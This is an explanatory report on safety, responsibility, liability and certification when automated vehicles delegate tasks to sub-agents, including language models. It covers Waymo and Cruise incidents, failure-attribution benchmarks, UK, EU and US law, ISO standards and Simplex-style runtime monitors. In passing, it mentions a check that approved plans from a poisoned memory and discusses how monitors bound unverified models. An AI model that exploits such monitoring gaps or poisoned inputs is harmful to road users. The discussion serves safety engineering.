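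People outside Waymo cannot tell from its official disengagement count how much help its cars were getting in 2020. The company publicly reported 21 disengagements that year, over more than 600,000 miles. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. The letter calls the reason for the gap unclear. The two figures may count different events, and one former employee's recollection is weak evidence.

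### What the incident record leaves out

Incidents enter the public record when somebody notices them and has a reason to report them. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, and the school district reports the violations they capture. A car that wrongly passes another kind of stopped vehicle is much less likely to be reported. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation in October 2025 based on one media report from Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar earlier incidents were likely, given how far the fleet was driving.

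Companies also control much of the evidence. California said it suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledged when it announced the results of its outside reviews. After the power cut, Waymo told the state utilities regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The figure of nearly 1,600 stoppages came out at the city's hearing in March.

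Incident records include some of the harm that helpers cause or fail to prevent, but their biggest gap is that they leave out almost all the harm that helpers prevent. If a remote employee correctly tells a car that a bus is loading children, the car stays where it is and nobody writes a report. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are a rare published count of ordinary successes, but the company doesn't say how many involved a remote check.

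Raw totals can mislead even when the reporting is good. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, and Waymo's own figure the following February was twice that. If the number of school bus violations had stayed constant over those months, the rate per mile would have halved.

The helpers in these cases were people or driving software, and none of the official findings attributes a failure to a language-model agent. But some of the lessons depend little on what the helper is. A language model could also answer "No" to an ambiguous question, and a car that waits for a model on a remote server needs a rule for when the server doesn't respond.

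Other lessons would change. A phone can't distract a model. A developer can also add computing capacity faster than it can hire and train staff, so the queue in San Francisco might have been shorter. But a model's errors could spread further than the Michigan employee's single wrong answer, which went to one car. A model that misreads a certain type of stop arm could give the same wrong answer to every car in the fleet that encounters one.

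## Who is responsible when one component delegates to another

After a collision, "who was responsible?" can mean four things: which component caused the harm, which component was assigned the task that went wrong, which person or firm could have prevented the harm, and who must pay or answer for it in law. The answers are often the same when one human is driving, but they often differ when the car relies on several components from several firms.

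Suppose a carmaker built the car at the road works by combining a scene interpreter, an orchestrator and a safety check, each from a different supplier. The signal is red, and the police officer is waving traffic through in the lane next to the car's. The interpreter misreads the gesture and reports that the officer is waving the car's own lane through. The orchestrator accepts the report because it is recent and in the right format. The safety check approves the plan because it allows a car to cross on red when an officer directs it to, and it finds the path clear. The car enters the junction and collides with a van that had been hidden behind a lorry.

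| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Which component caused the harm? | All three. A different output from any one of them would have kept the car at the line. |
| Which component had the task? | The interpreter had to read the gesture, the orchestrator had to decide whether to use the reading, and the check had to test the path. No component had to confirm that the officer meant this car. |
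| Who could have prevented it? | Each supplier, by improving its own part, and the carmaker, which let one unconfirmed reading release the car from a red light. |
| Who must pay or answer in law? | It depends on the country, and the answer need not match any of the others. |

### Three full causes of one collision

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure how far each component was responsible. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, perhaps after you first change some other facts. If k is the smallest number of other facts you have to change, the event's degree of responsibility is

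1/(k + 1).

In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing it alone changes the result. In an 11–0 win, five other votes have to change before any single vote could change the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

At the road works, correcting the interpreter, the orchestrator or the check alone prevents the collision, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. These degrees are not shares and don't have to add up to 1, so they are no reason to give each supplier a third of the responsibility.

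A component's degree of responsibility falls when errors are redundant. Suppose the car had two interpreters, both misread the officer, and the orchestrator acted on a report from either. Correcting one interpreter would no longer prevent the collision, so each would have a degree of 1/2, while the orchestrator and the check would stay at 1. The measure is therefore a poor basis for dividing the cost of a collision, because adding a second faulty interpreter halves the first one's responsibility without making it any better.

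The result also depends on how an analyst models the system. If the safety check cannot tell whom the officer meant, then "the check rejects the plan" may not be a realistic alternative. The analyst might replace it with the carmaker's decision to allow an exception for officers, which moves the responsibility from a supplier to the carmaker. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers how normal each event was, since this affects what people call a cause. This refinement would probably single out the misreading, because the orchestrator and the check both worked as designed, although the design itself could still be bad.

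There is some evidence that the basic measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. The measure is therefore useful for anticipating public reaction, though courts use their own tests.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it believes before it acts. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

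Software suppliers have beliefs in the relevant sense, although their software does not. Suppose the check's supplier expects the orchestrator to reject 90% of misread gestures, and every misreading that passes both components leads to a collision. Given a misreading, the supplier's degree of blame for allowing the officer exception is 0.1. But if, according to its documentation, the orchestrator tests only format and age, the supplier should have known that it would reject no misread gestures, and the degree of blame becomes 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects.

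All three suppliers could hold such beliefs about one another. Judged by its own beliefs, each would then bear little blame for a collision, even though each is fully responsible for it.

### How well failures can be traced

These calculations assume that investigators already know what each component did. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the main test of whether software can work this out from a log. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. Each failure is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

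The best method for finding the agent gave the model the whole log and was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step went through the log step by step and was right 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 11.6% for random guessing, averaged in the same way. Three experts also found the task hard, taking about 84 hours to produce the labels and initially being unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

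Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On the same 184 failures, it found the agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 52.7%. Part of the gain comes from newer models. Using the same model as *DeFA*, the three methods from 2025 found the step in 18% to 32% of cases. The two papers also average their results differently, so the comparison over time is only approximate.

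*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher accuracy, 90.86%, in identifying the faulty step on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), that benchmark's failures come from inserting one error into runs that had originally succeeded. On failures that arose naturally in another benchmark, RecordRoute found the step only 27.06% of the time.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason for the gap. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier that reads the reasoning of one step at a time finds 95% to 100% of the inserted errors. It never compares a step with earlier steps, so it must be responding to how the inserted text is written. These two systems supply 57% of the benchmark's text failures. RecordRoute also scores each step on its own, based on its wording, so its 90.86% is probably weak evidence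 that it can trace an error through a chain of components.

The benchmarks disagree about which component is responsible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component has the explicit job of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame that component. In the road works case, the interpreter is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But if the orchestrator is specified to verify gestures, the same log makes the orchestrator responsible under Chen and colleagues' definition. Most methods also assume a single cause, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, whereas the collision has at least three.

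Failures should be easier to trace in a car with three components that exchange messages in a fixed format and order than in a long conversation between agents. The benchmark figures are more relevant to failures inside a sub-agent that reasons over many steps and calls tools. For such a sub-agent, even the best result on naturally occurring failures is too low for a court or the parties to a supplier dispute to rely on without human investigators.

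### What a vehicle log must record

Chen and colleagues measured how the contents of a log affect the ability to find the faulty step. With complete records, their standard method found it in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs each agent had received, and to 17% without the description of the system and its settings as well. Logging only outputs therefore reduced the method's success rate by almost half.

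For the officer example, a complete record would need at least:

- the images and other inputs the interpreter received, with the time of capture
- the interpreter's report and the results of any tools it called
- every report the orchestrator received, what it did with each one, and which rule it applied
- the plan and the picture of the surroundings that the safety check received, with the result of each test
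- the version and settings of every component, including any model on a remote server
- the command that reached the controls, and which component had authority at that moment

All of this needs timestamps from the same clock. If the interpreter's clock is a second ahead of the orchestrator's, investigators can't tell whether the orchestrator acted on an out-of-date gesture.

Investigators could then replay the incident with one component corrected. Chockler and Halpern use this test to define a cause, as do Zhang and colleagues. A language model may not repeat its mistake, so investigators would have to run it many times and report how often it misreads the officer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rerunning the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The log should also include the interpreter's written reasoning, but investigators should treat it as one more output, because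 Manalu and colleagues' experiments showed that such text can have little influence on the path a car takes.

Existing recording rules help to establish whether a person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a record of events such as switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. At the road works, this record would show that the system was driving, but not which component misread the officer.

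Another problem is that crash recorders save data only when they detect an impact or something close to one, so they can miss an error that causes no collision, such as wrongly passing a school bus. To trace delegation, a recorder would have to save data whenever a sub-agent's output changes what the car does, even if no crash follows.

### Many hands and crumple zones

Delegation raises what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added that people often make the problem worse by blaming the computer.

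Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what they could have known, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. At the road works, this means asking who approved the officer exception, who had seen the interpreter's error rate, and whether the two ever spoke. Even a perfect component log would not contain the answers, which are in meeting notes, test reports and emails.

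Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may be safe individually but not together, even when one organisation controls them all. If three suppliers each provide a component, each can show that its own part met its specification, but it's possible that nobody was responsible for testing the parts together.

When responsibility is divided among many parties, the person nearest the accident can end up with the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In the Tempe case, the safety operator pleaded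 guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no charges against Uber.

The idea is persuasive but can excuse too much, since the Tempe operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road. A fairer test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The Waymo employee who answered "No" about the school bus is harder to judge by that test, because the question was ambiguous and the public record doesn't yet show how clear the images were or how long the employee had to answer.

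### Delegating a task along with accountability

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up a task, and that it needs clear limits on each role and some way of monitoring the work. In a chain of agents, the middle agent is accountable for the work of the agent below it. The paper also recommends dividing tasks into pieces whose results someone can verify.

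This helps explain the collision. The interpreter gained the authority to release the car from a red light, but nothing monitored whether its readings were right. The orchestrator checked only the format and age of the report.

The account is hard to apply to cars because a strict requirement to verify every result would rule out delegating tasks such as reading an officer's gesture, which the rest of the stack can't check.

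A more basic objection is that software can't be accountable in the way a contractor can. It owns nothing, and a fine or a prison sentence has no effect on it. An orchestrator can keep records and reject bad work, but a person or a firm has to answer for what it does. Tomašev and colleagues mostly discuss agents that find and hire one another as they go, which makes it hard to work out who is responsible for each agent. In a car, engineers fix most of these relationships before the sale, so the carmaker can write down in advance which firm is responsible for which component.

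The word "transfer" is also risky because if accountability passes entirely to the interpreter's supplier, the orchestrator's supplier has less reason to check the interpreter's reports. It seems better for the delegator to remain fully accountable and the delegate to become accountable too. Chockler and Halpern's measure allows this, since one component's degree of responsibility doesn't fall just because another's is high.

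### The law in December 2026

Great Britain has chosen to make one firm responsible for how an automated vehicle drives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which can be the carmaker or the software developer. Regulators can fine this entity, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The entity commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than to assign blame.

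Even this scheme can involve two firms, because a vehicle that travels without anyone responsible for taking over also needs a licensed operator, which may be a different company from the authorised entity. In June 2025 the government planned to complete the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

Compensation is handled separately, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim, then can claim the money back from anyone else who is liable. The van driver at the road works would not need to know that the car had an interpreter to be compensated, but the insurer would need to know to recover its money.

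European Union law instead lets the victim sue more than one company. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The van driver could therefore sue the carmaker, the interpreter's supplier, or both.

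The van driver still has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage. One misread gesture does not prove that the interpreter is defective, since no interpreter will be perfect. It may be easier to prove that the car is defective if it drives into cross traffic because of a single unconfirmed reading. A component supplier has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. The interpreter's supplier could say that it sold a tool for describing scenes and that the carmaker chose to let the tool override a red light.

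Logs matter here because a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so a firm that never recorded the interpreter's inputs has no record of them to disclose. But the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Poor records may therefore hurt the firm that kept them, though it will take some years of cases to show how much.

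In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Neither law determines who compensates an injured person, which usually depends on negligence or product liability law.

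American courts have not settled whether software by itself counts as a product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective. The supplier is also liable if it played a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. A supplier that helps a carmaker tune an orchestrator may therefore become liable for defects in the combined system.

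Juries can also divide responsibility by percentage. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver assistance, and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The driver in that case was supposed to be supervising. With three software suppliers and no driver, a jury would have to divide responsibility between components that could each have prevented the collision on their own, and it could not determine the shares from the causal facts alone.

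### One answerable firm and the contracts behind it

Holding a single entity responsible works fairly well for victims. An injured van driver can't be expected to work out which of three programs misread a police officer, and shouldn't have to wait while the suppliers argue about it. Holding one entity responsible also gives it a strong reason to test the components together.

The suppliers still have this argument, but in private. The answerable firm pays, then recovers what it can under its contracts. The interpreter's supplier may have limited its liability to the price of the software, which could be far less than the cost of one serious injury. If that supplier is a large AI company and the carmaker is one small customer among thousands, the carmaker may have little power to negotiate. A large carmaker can also push costs onto a small supplier that can't pay them.

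Under EU law, firms can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, but they can divide the cost among themselves. The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its losses from a small software firm if that firm's component turns out to be defective. That may help small suppliers enter the market, but it weakens their financial reason to prevent defects.

The more serious problem is that a firm can be legally responsible for a component it can't inspect or control. If the interpreter runs on a model whose supplier keeps the weights private and updates them remotely, the carmaker may not know that the component has changed until it behaves differently. Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed, but making an organisation legally responsible doesn't give it that control.

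A carmaker can use its contract with a supplier to require notice before any version change, measured error rates for the tasks it delegates, access to the supplier's test results, and logs in a shared format that investigators can read. The contract can also set out how the firms will divide the cost when several components could each have prevented the harm. A carmaker that can't get these terms can still give the component less authority, for example by letting the interpreter hold the car at a green light but never release it from a red one.

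## What must be verified again when an agent is added

A carmaker that is responsible for an agent from a supplier must also show that the whole car is safe with that agent installed. Much of its evidence, such as test miles, simulator runs and proofs about the code, may date from before the agent was added. How much of this evidence is still valid depends on what the agent can change.

### How many miles a change can cost

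Road miles are the slowest evidence to replace. If a car fails at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than r, you need enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r.

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. If one death occurred, it would need about 435 million miles. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

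A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet now drives over four million miles a week and covers that distance in about 16 months, but its software changes much more often than that. A software change in August 2025 sometimes made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses, and Waymo took until November to fix it. NHTSA estimated at the time that the fleet drove two million miles a week, which means it drove roughly 25 million miles between the change and the fix. The miles driven before August were poor evidence of how the cars behaved after the change.

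Restarting the count after every change would be too strict, though. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, points out that developers always have other grounds for confidence in a car. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence, and later work by the same group allows for a change in the car or its use. Strong claims are still hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on how confident you were at the start.

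A developer can keep more of the old evidence if it can prove that the agent does nothing most of the time. Suppose the agent affects one mile in a thousand, and the developer wants to show that it adds no more than a tenth of the human death rate. The old evidence still applies to the other 999 miles. On the affected miles, the agent may add up to 1.09 deaths per million miles, so the developer needs about 2.75 million affected miles without a death. Collecting them in ordinary traffic would take 2.75 billion miles of driving, or about 13 years for Waymo's fleet. Because road testing would take so long, the developer has to stage the situations in which the agent acts.

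### Thirty-two versions of one car

Five optional agents that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the base stack with all five off. If each agent also has three versions in service, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With only one version of each agent, but with the order in which their outputs arrive able to change what the car does, there are 326. Waymo's fleet would need about 42 years to drive 275 million miles in each of the original 32 combinations.

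Testers don't need to try every combination of agents, because six well-chosen combinations put every pair through all four of its on-off states. Those six could expose a problem like the one in Eslami and Yu's stability analysis, where either of two agents is harmless alone but together they use up the margin. They could still miss a fault that occurs only when three agents interact.

The developer can also forbid most combinations of agents. If the car may run only with all five agents, with any one missing, or with none, seven combinations remain. But then the car has to switch between combinations while moving, and the developer has to test those switches too. ROSE-Drive's direct-handover version collided four times, although it used the same skills as the full system.

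Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to harm, and looking for different kinds of evidence that agree, because nobody understands language models well enough to rely on one test. One of the six failure modes they list is that agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. Switching agents off one at a time would not reveal this, so testers also need inputs that are hard for all the agents at once.

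### A contract for a speed limit

Contracts like those for ROSE-Drive's skills, which pair assumptions about inputs with guarantees about outputs, reduce retesting. If a replacement meets the same contract, engineers can keep any proof that relied only on that contract.

Take a scene sub-agent, built on a VLM, that looks for reasons to slow down, such as road works or children near the kerb. It may only lower the speed limit. Each message contains a speed v and the time when the camera took the image, and the message expires four seconds after that time. If L is the base stack's own limit, the safety check applies

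limit = min(L, max(v, 30 km/h))

while the message is valid, and L otherwise. It also never brakes harder than 1.5 metres per second squared to comply with the sub-agent.

| Component | May assume | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scene sub-agent | Images arrive with the correct capture time. | Messages have the fixed format. The speed is lower when the scene calls for it. |
| Safety check | The two clocks agree to within 0.1 seconds. The base stack supplies L. | The limit never exceeds L. No message has any effect more than 4.1 seconds after its image. Braking on the sub-agent's account stays within 1.5 metres per second squared. |

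Engineers can prove everything in the check's last column. The minimum of L and another number can't exceed L. This proof doesn't depend on the VLM, so it holds even if the VLM makes mistakes, is hacked or is replaced. A model checker, which explores every state that a small program can reach, can confirm that the code also keeps the result within L when messages are lost, repeated or out of order.

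Working through the contract also exposes design faults. Without the 30 km/h floor, a sub-agent that may "only lower" the limit could lower it to zero and stop the car. Less obviously, the expiry can produce a speed limit that comes and goes. Suppose the car is doing 80 km/h and a message lowering the limit to 50 arrives 1.2 seconds after its image. In the remaining 2.8 seconds, the car slows only to about 65 before the message expires, then speeds up again unless the sub-agent has sent another. The planner may never have handled such a limit, so engineers have to test the planner again even though nobody changed its code.

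The sub-agent's guarantee, that the speed is lower when the scene requires it, remains unproved. A proof needs an exact statement of what is correct, and road rules are rarely exact. Hawasly and colleagues cite Britain's Highway Code, which instructs drivers who have overtaken to move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in". No formula defines the scenes that require 50 km/h. Even with such a formula, the proof would have to cover every possible camera image and a network with billions of parameters. Testing is useful for measuring how often the sub-agent is right on a sample of scenes, but the results don't automatically apply to the next version of the model.

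### Proofs for small models, monitors for large ones

Engineers can prove properties of some learned components. Hawasly and colleagues describe GRIT, which infers where other vehicles are heading using decision trees learned from recorded traffic. A tree is a series of simple tests, so GRIT's developers could translate it into logic and have a solver check whether any input would violate a stated property. In four urban scenarios, GRIT was about as accurate as deep-learning methods. The proof covers what the tree infers from its inputs, but not whether perception supplied the right inputs.

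The recent driving systems built on language models instead monitor each output as the car drives. AutoAgent0's fixed check, with braking as the fallback, prevented most collisions in simulation, but Eslami and Yu's check approved every plan that came from a poisoned memory.

A monitor has to test the trajectory itself, because Manalu and colleagues' results suggest that the model's written reasoning, though easier to read, is often the wrong thing to check.

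### Interference and independence in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a car's electronics and software, the developer has to show freedom from interference before an agent shares a computer with the driving stack. This means that a failure in one component cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. Software can interfere by taking too much processor time, overwriting another program's memory, corrupting or delaying messages, or sending too many messages.

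Autoware's controller runs every 30 milliseconds. If a VLM holds a shared processor for 100 milliseconds, the car could miss three control updates in a row, even if nothing uses the VLM's answer. Engineers prevent this with processor-time budgets, separate memory and message counters, which they test on the real hardware under full load. Tests in CARLA's synchronous mode can't show that these measures work because the simulator waits for late commands. Without freedom from interference, the developer has to build everything that shares the computer to the highest ASIL of any component on it, and there is no accepted way to develop a large language model to ASIL D.

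ASIL decomposition seems to avoid this problem. It lets a developer split one safety requirement between redundant components that can have lower ratings. An ASIL D requirement may become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM, where QM (quality management) means ordinary good practice with no further requirements from the standard. A developer might hope to combine an ASIL B planner with an ASIL B interpreter and claim D for the pair.

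The standard allows this only if each component can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are independent. Independence is stricter than freedom from interference because it also rules out common-cause failures. Two lower-rated components can replace a higher-rated one only if they rarely fail at the same time. If the interpreter shared a camera with the planner, a camera fault could make both fail at once, even if the interpreter ran on its own computer.

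D plus QM is the realistic option for a language model. The safety check must meet the full ASIL D requirement, as in the speed limit contract, and the sub-agent gets no safety credit. The developer therefore can't use the sub-agent as a reason to relax the rest of the stack.

### What the other standards ask for

An interpreter can misread an officer even when its software works as its developers built it. ISO 26262 doesn't treat this as a malfunction, but ISO 21448 (2022) covers it as a hazard that comes from the limits of a function rather than from a fault. The developer has to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose such a limit. For the interpreter, these might include low sun behind the officer, dark gloves, or an officer who faces one lane while waving to another. The developer then tests the known hazardous scenes, searches for unknown ones, argues that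 the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps watching for new conditions once the car is in use.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements specific to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements on the learned component, evidence that the training and test data suit those requirements, an argument that ties the evidence together, and monitoring in operation. The data requirement is harder to meet for a carmaker that rents a general-purpose model with undisclosed training data. The carmaker has to rely more on its own tests, for instance of whether the model correctly interprets police gestures in each country where the car is sold.

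UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. It calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. When the developer adds an agent, it has to find every claim that the agent affects. For example, adding the interpreter creates an exception to the claim "The car waits at a red light", and that exception needs its own evidence.

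### Five ways to mishandle the officer

Hawasly and colleagues, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, note that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson and her colleagues developed, therefore examines the commands that components give one another. Analysts list the harms to avoid, draw a diagram of what controls what, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. Then they work out what could cause each unsafe action and write requirements to prevent it.

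At the road works, the control action that matters most is the release from the red light:

| Unsafe control action | What happens | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The officer is waving the next lane through, and the car enters cross traffic. | A release must name the lane and have support from a second source. |
| Missing | The officer waves the car on, but no release comes. Drivers behind pull out round the stopped car. | After a set time, the car requests help or pulls over if it can. |
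| Too late | The model takes three seconds, and the officer has meanwhile raised a palm. | The car may start to cross only on an image less than a second old. |
| Held too long | The release is still valid at another red light 80 metres further on. | A release ends at the far side of the junction. |
| Stopped too soon | The release expires when the car is halfway across, and the car brakes in the path of other traffic. | Once over the line, the car clears the junction unless its path is blocked. |

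The third and fifth rows conflict. A short expiry stops the car from acting on an old gesture but can strand it in the junction, so the expiry must limit when the car starts to cross, not whether it finishes. Testing how accurately the interpreter reads gestures would miss the last three rows, because the reading is correct in each. In the last row, every component may be meeting its specification.

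STPA can also catch hazards that developers add deliberately, such as Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe. But it gives no probabilities, and it depends on analysts thinking of the officer. The analysis also grows quickly. Five agents with two control actions each produce 50 entries, not counting cases where two agents act at the same time.

### The UN regulation in December 2026

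Approval authorities in many countries will soon assess much of this evidence under a common set of rules. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for identical rules on automated driving systems under two treaties. According to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

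In December 2026 the version under the 1958 agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected. AFP counts 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. A UN official expects it to enter into force in January 2027. The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, does not directly bind any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed that agreement is expected to start incorporating the text into its own rules. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so.

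The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and to use test environments, including simulators, that meet credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). The manufacturer must also show in a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it in service and record safety data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft that a UN working party approved in January set no numerical performance thresholds and required no particular technology, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A carmaker may therefore include a language model if it can justify doing so, and the audits of its safety management system continue after the sale.

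The rules on updates are less settled. In May 2026 the drafters listed "system updates and thresholds" for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An older UN regulation, No. 156, already requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. But it is hard to say in advance how large a change to a VLM must be before the authority should re-examine the car.

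Several governments raised related problems in October papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI, covering data, testing and change control, so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. This would suit a supplier that retrains its model every month. It seems reasonable for a sub-agent that can only lower the speed limit, but much less reasonable for one that can release a car from a red light, because a well-run process can still produce a worse model. Britain considered approving a driving system separately from the car, and warned that suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear. Another British paper suggests possible requirements for how a car behaves when the remote support it expects doesn't come, which was the problem in San Francisco's power cut.

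European Union law already requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### Whether bounded outputs put the sub-agent outside certification

A supplier could argue that only the safety check needs certification, not its sub-agent. On this view, the sub-agent can't make the car do anything new if the check provably keeps the speed at or below the base stack's limit and engineers have already verified the base stack up to that limit.

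The argument is right that nobody has to prove the VLM never produces nonsense, and that the proofs about the check still hold for every new version of the model. But even when the car does nothing new in any given situation, the sub-agent changes which situations the car gets into.

Suppose the base stack causes 1 harm per 100 million miles when it keeps up with traffic and 20 when it is much slower than the cars around it, because they brake behind it and cut in. Without the sub-agent, the car is much slower than traffic on 1% of its miles, and the overall rate is

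0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19.

If the sub-agent is overcautious and raises that share to 5%, the rate becomes

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95.

The risk rises by 64%, even though every message complied with the contract and the base stack drove exactly as before in both kinds of traffic. These figures are invented, and slowing down near real road works could prevent more harm than it causes. The proof about the speed limit can't show whether it does.

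A sub-agent that only chooses routes is even further from the controls, but it could send the car past a school as school lets out instead of along a main road where the system has driven millions of miles. Similarly, Waymo's confirmation checks at dark traffic signals could only make a car wait, yet during San Francisco's power cut they left cars blocking the streets.

The certification evidence therefore has to include how often the car meets each kind of situation with the sub-agent on and off. Measuring this takes far less driving than measuring deaths. In the example, 10,000 miles of driving would include about 100 miles well below traffic speed without the sub-agent and about 500 with it.

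## Design rules that keep an added agent bounded, and how well each is supported

Aircraft and process-control engineers have long paired components they couldn't verify with simpler ones that can overrule them. They call this runtime assurance, and most of the design rules for agents in cars build on it.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The fast program may reorder the list but not change what is in it. If it finishes before a timer runs out, a simple test checks whether the list is in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list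 instead, so the result is always correct.

No quick test can show whether a driving plan is correct in this sense, so Simplex checks whether the car could still recover after carrying out the next command. An advanced controller normally drives, with a verified baseline controller as backup. A decision module rejects any command that might put the vehicle in a state where the baseline controller can't keep it safe. It allows all other commands without requiring proof that the plan is correct.

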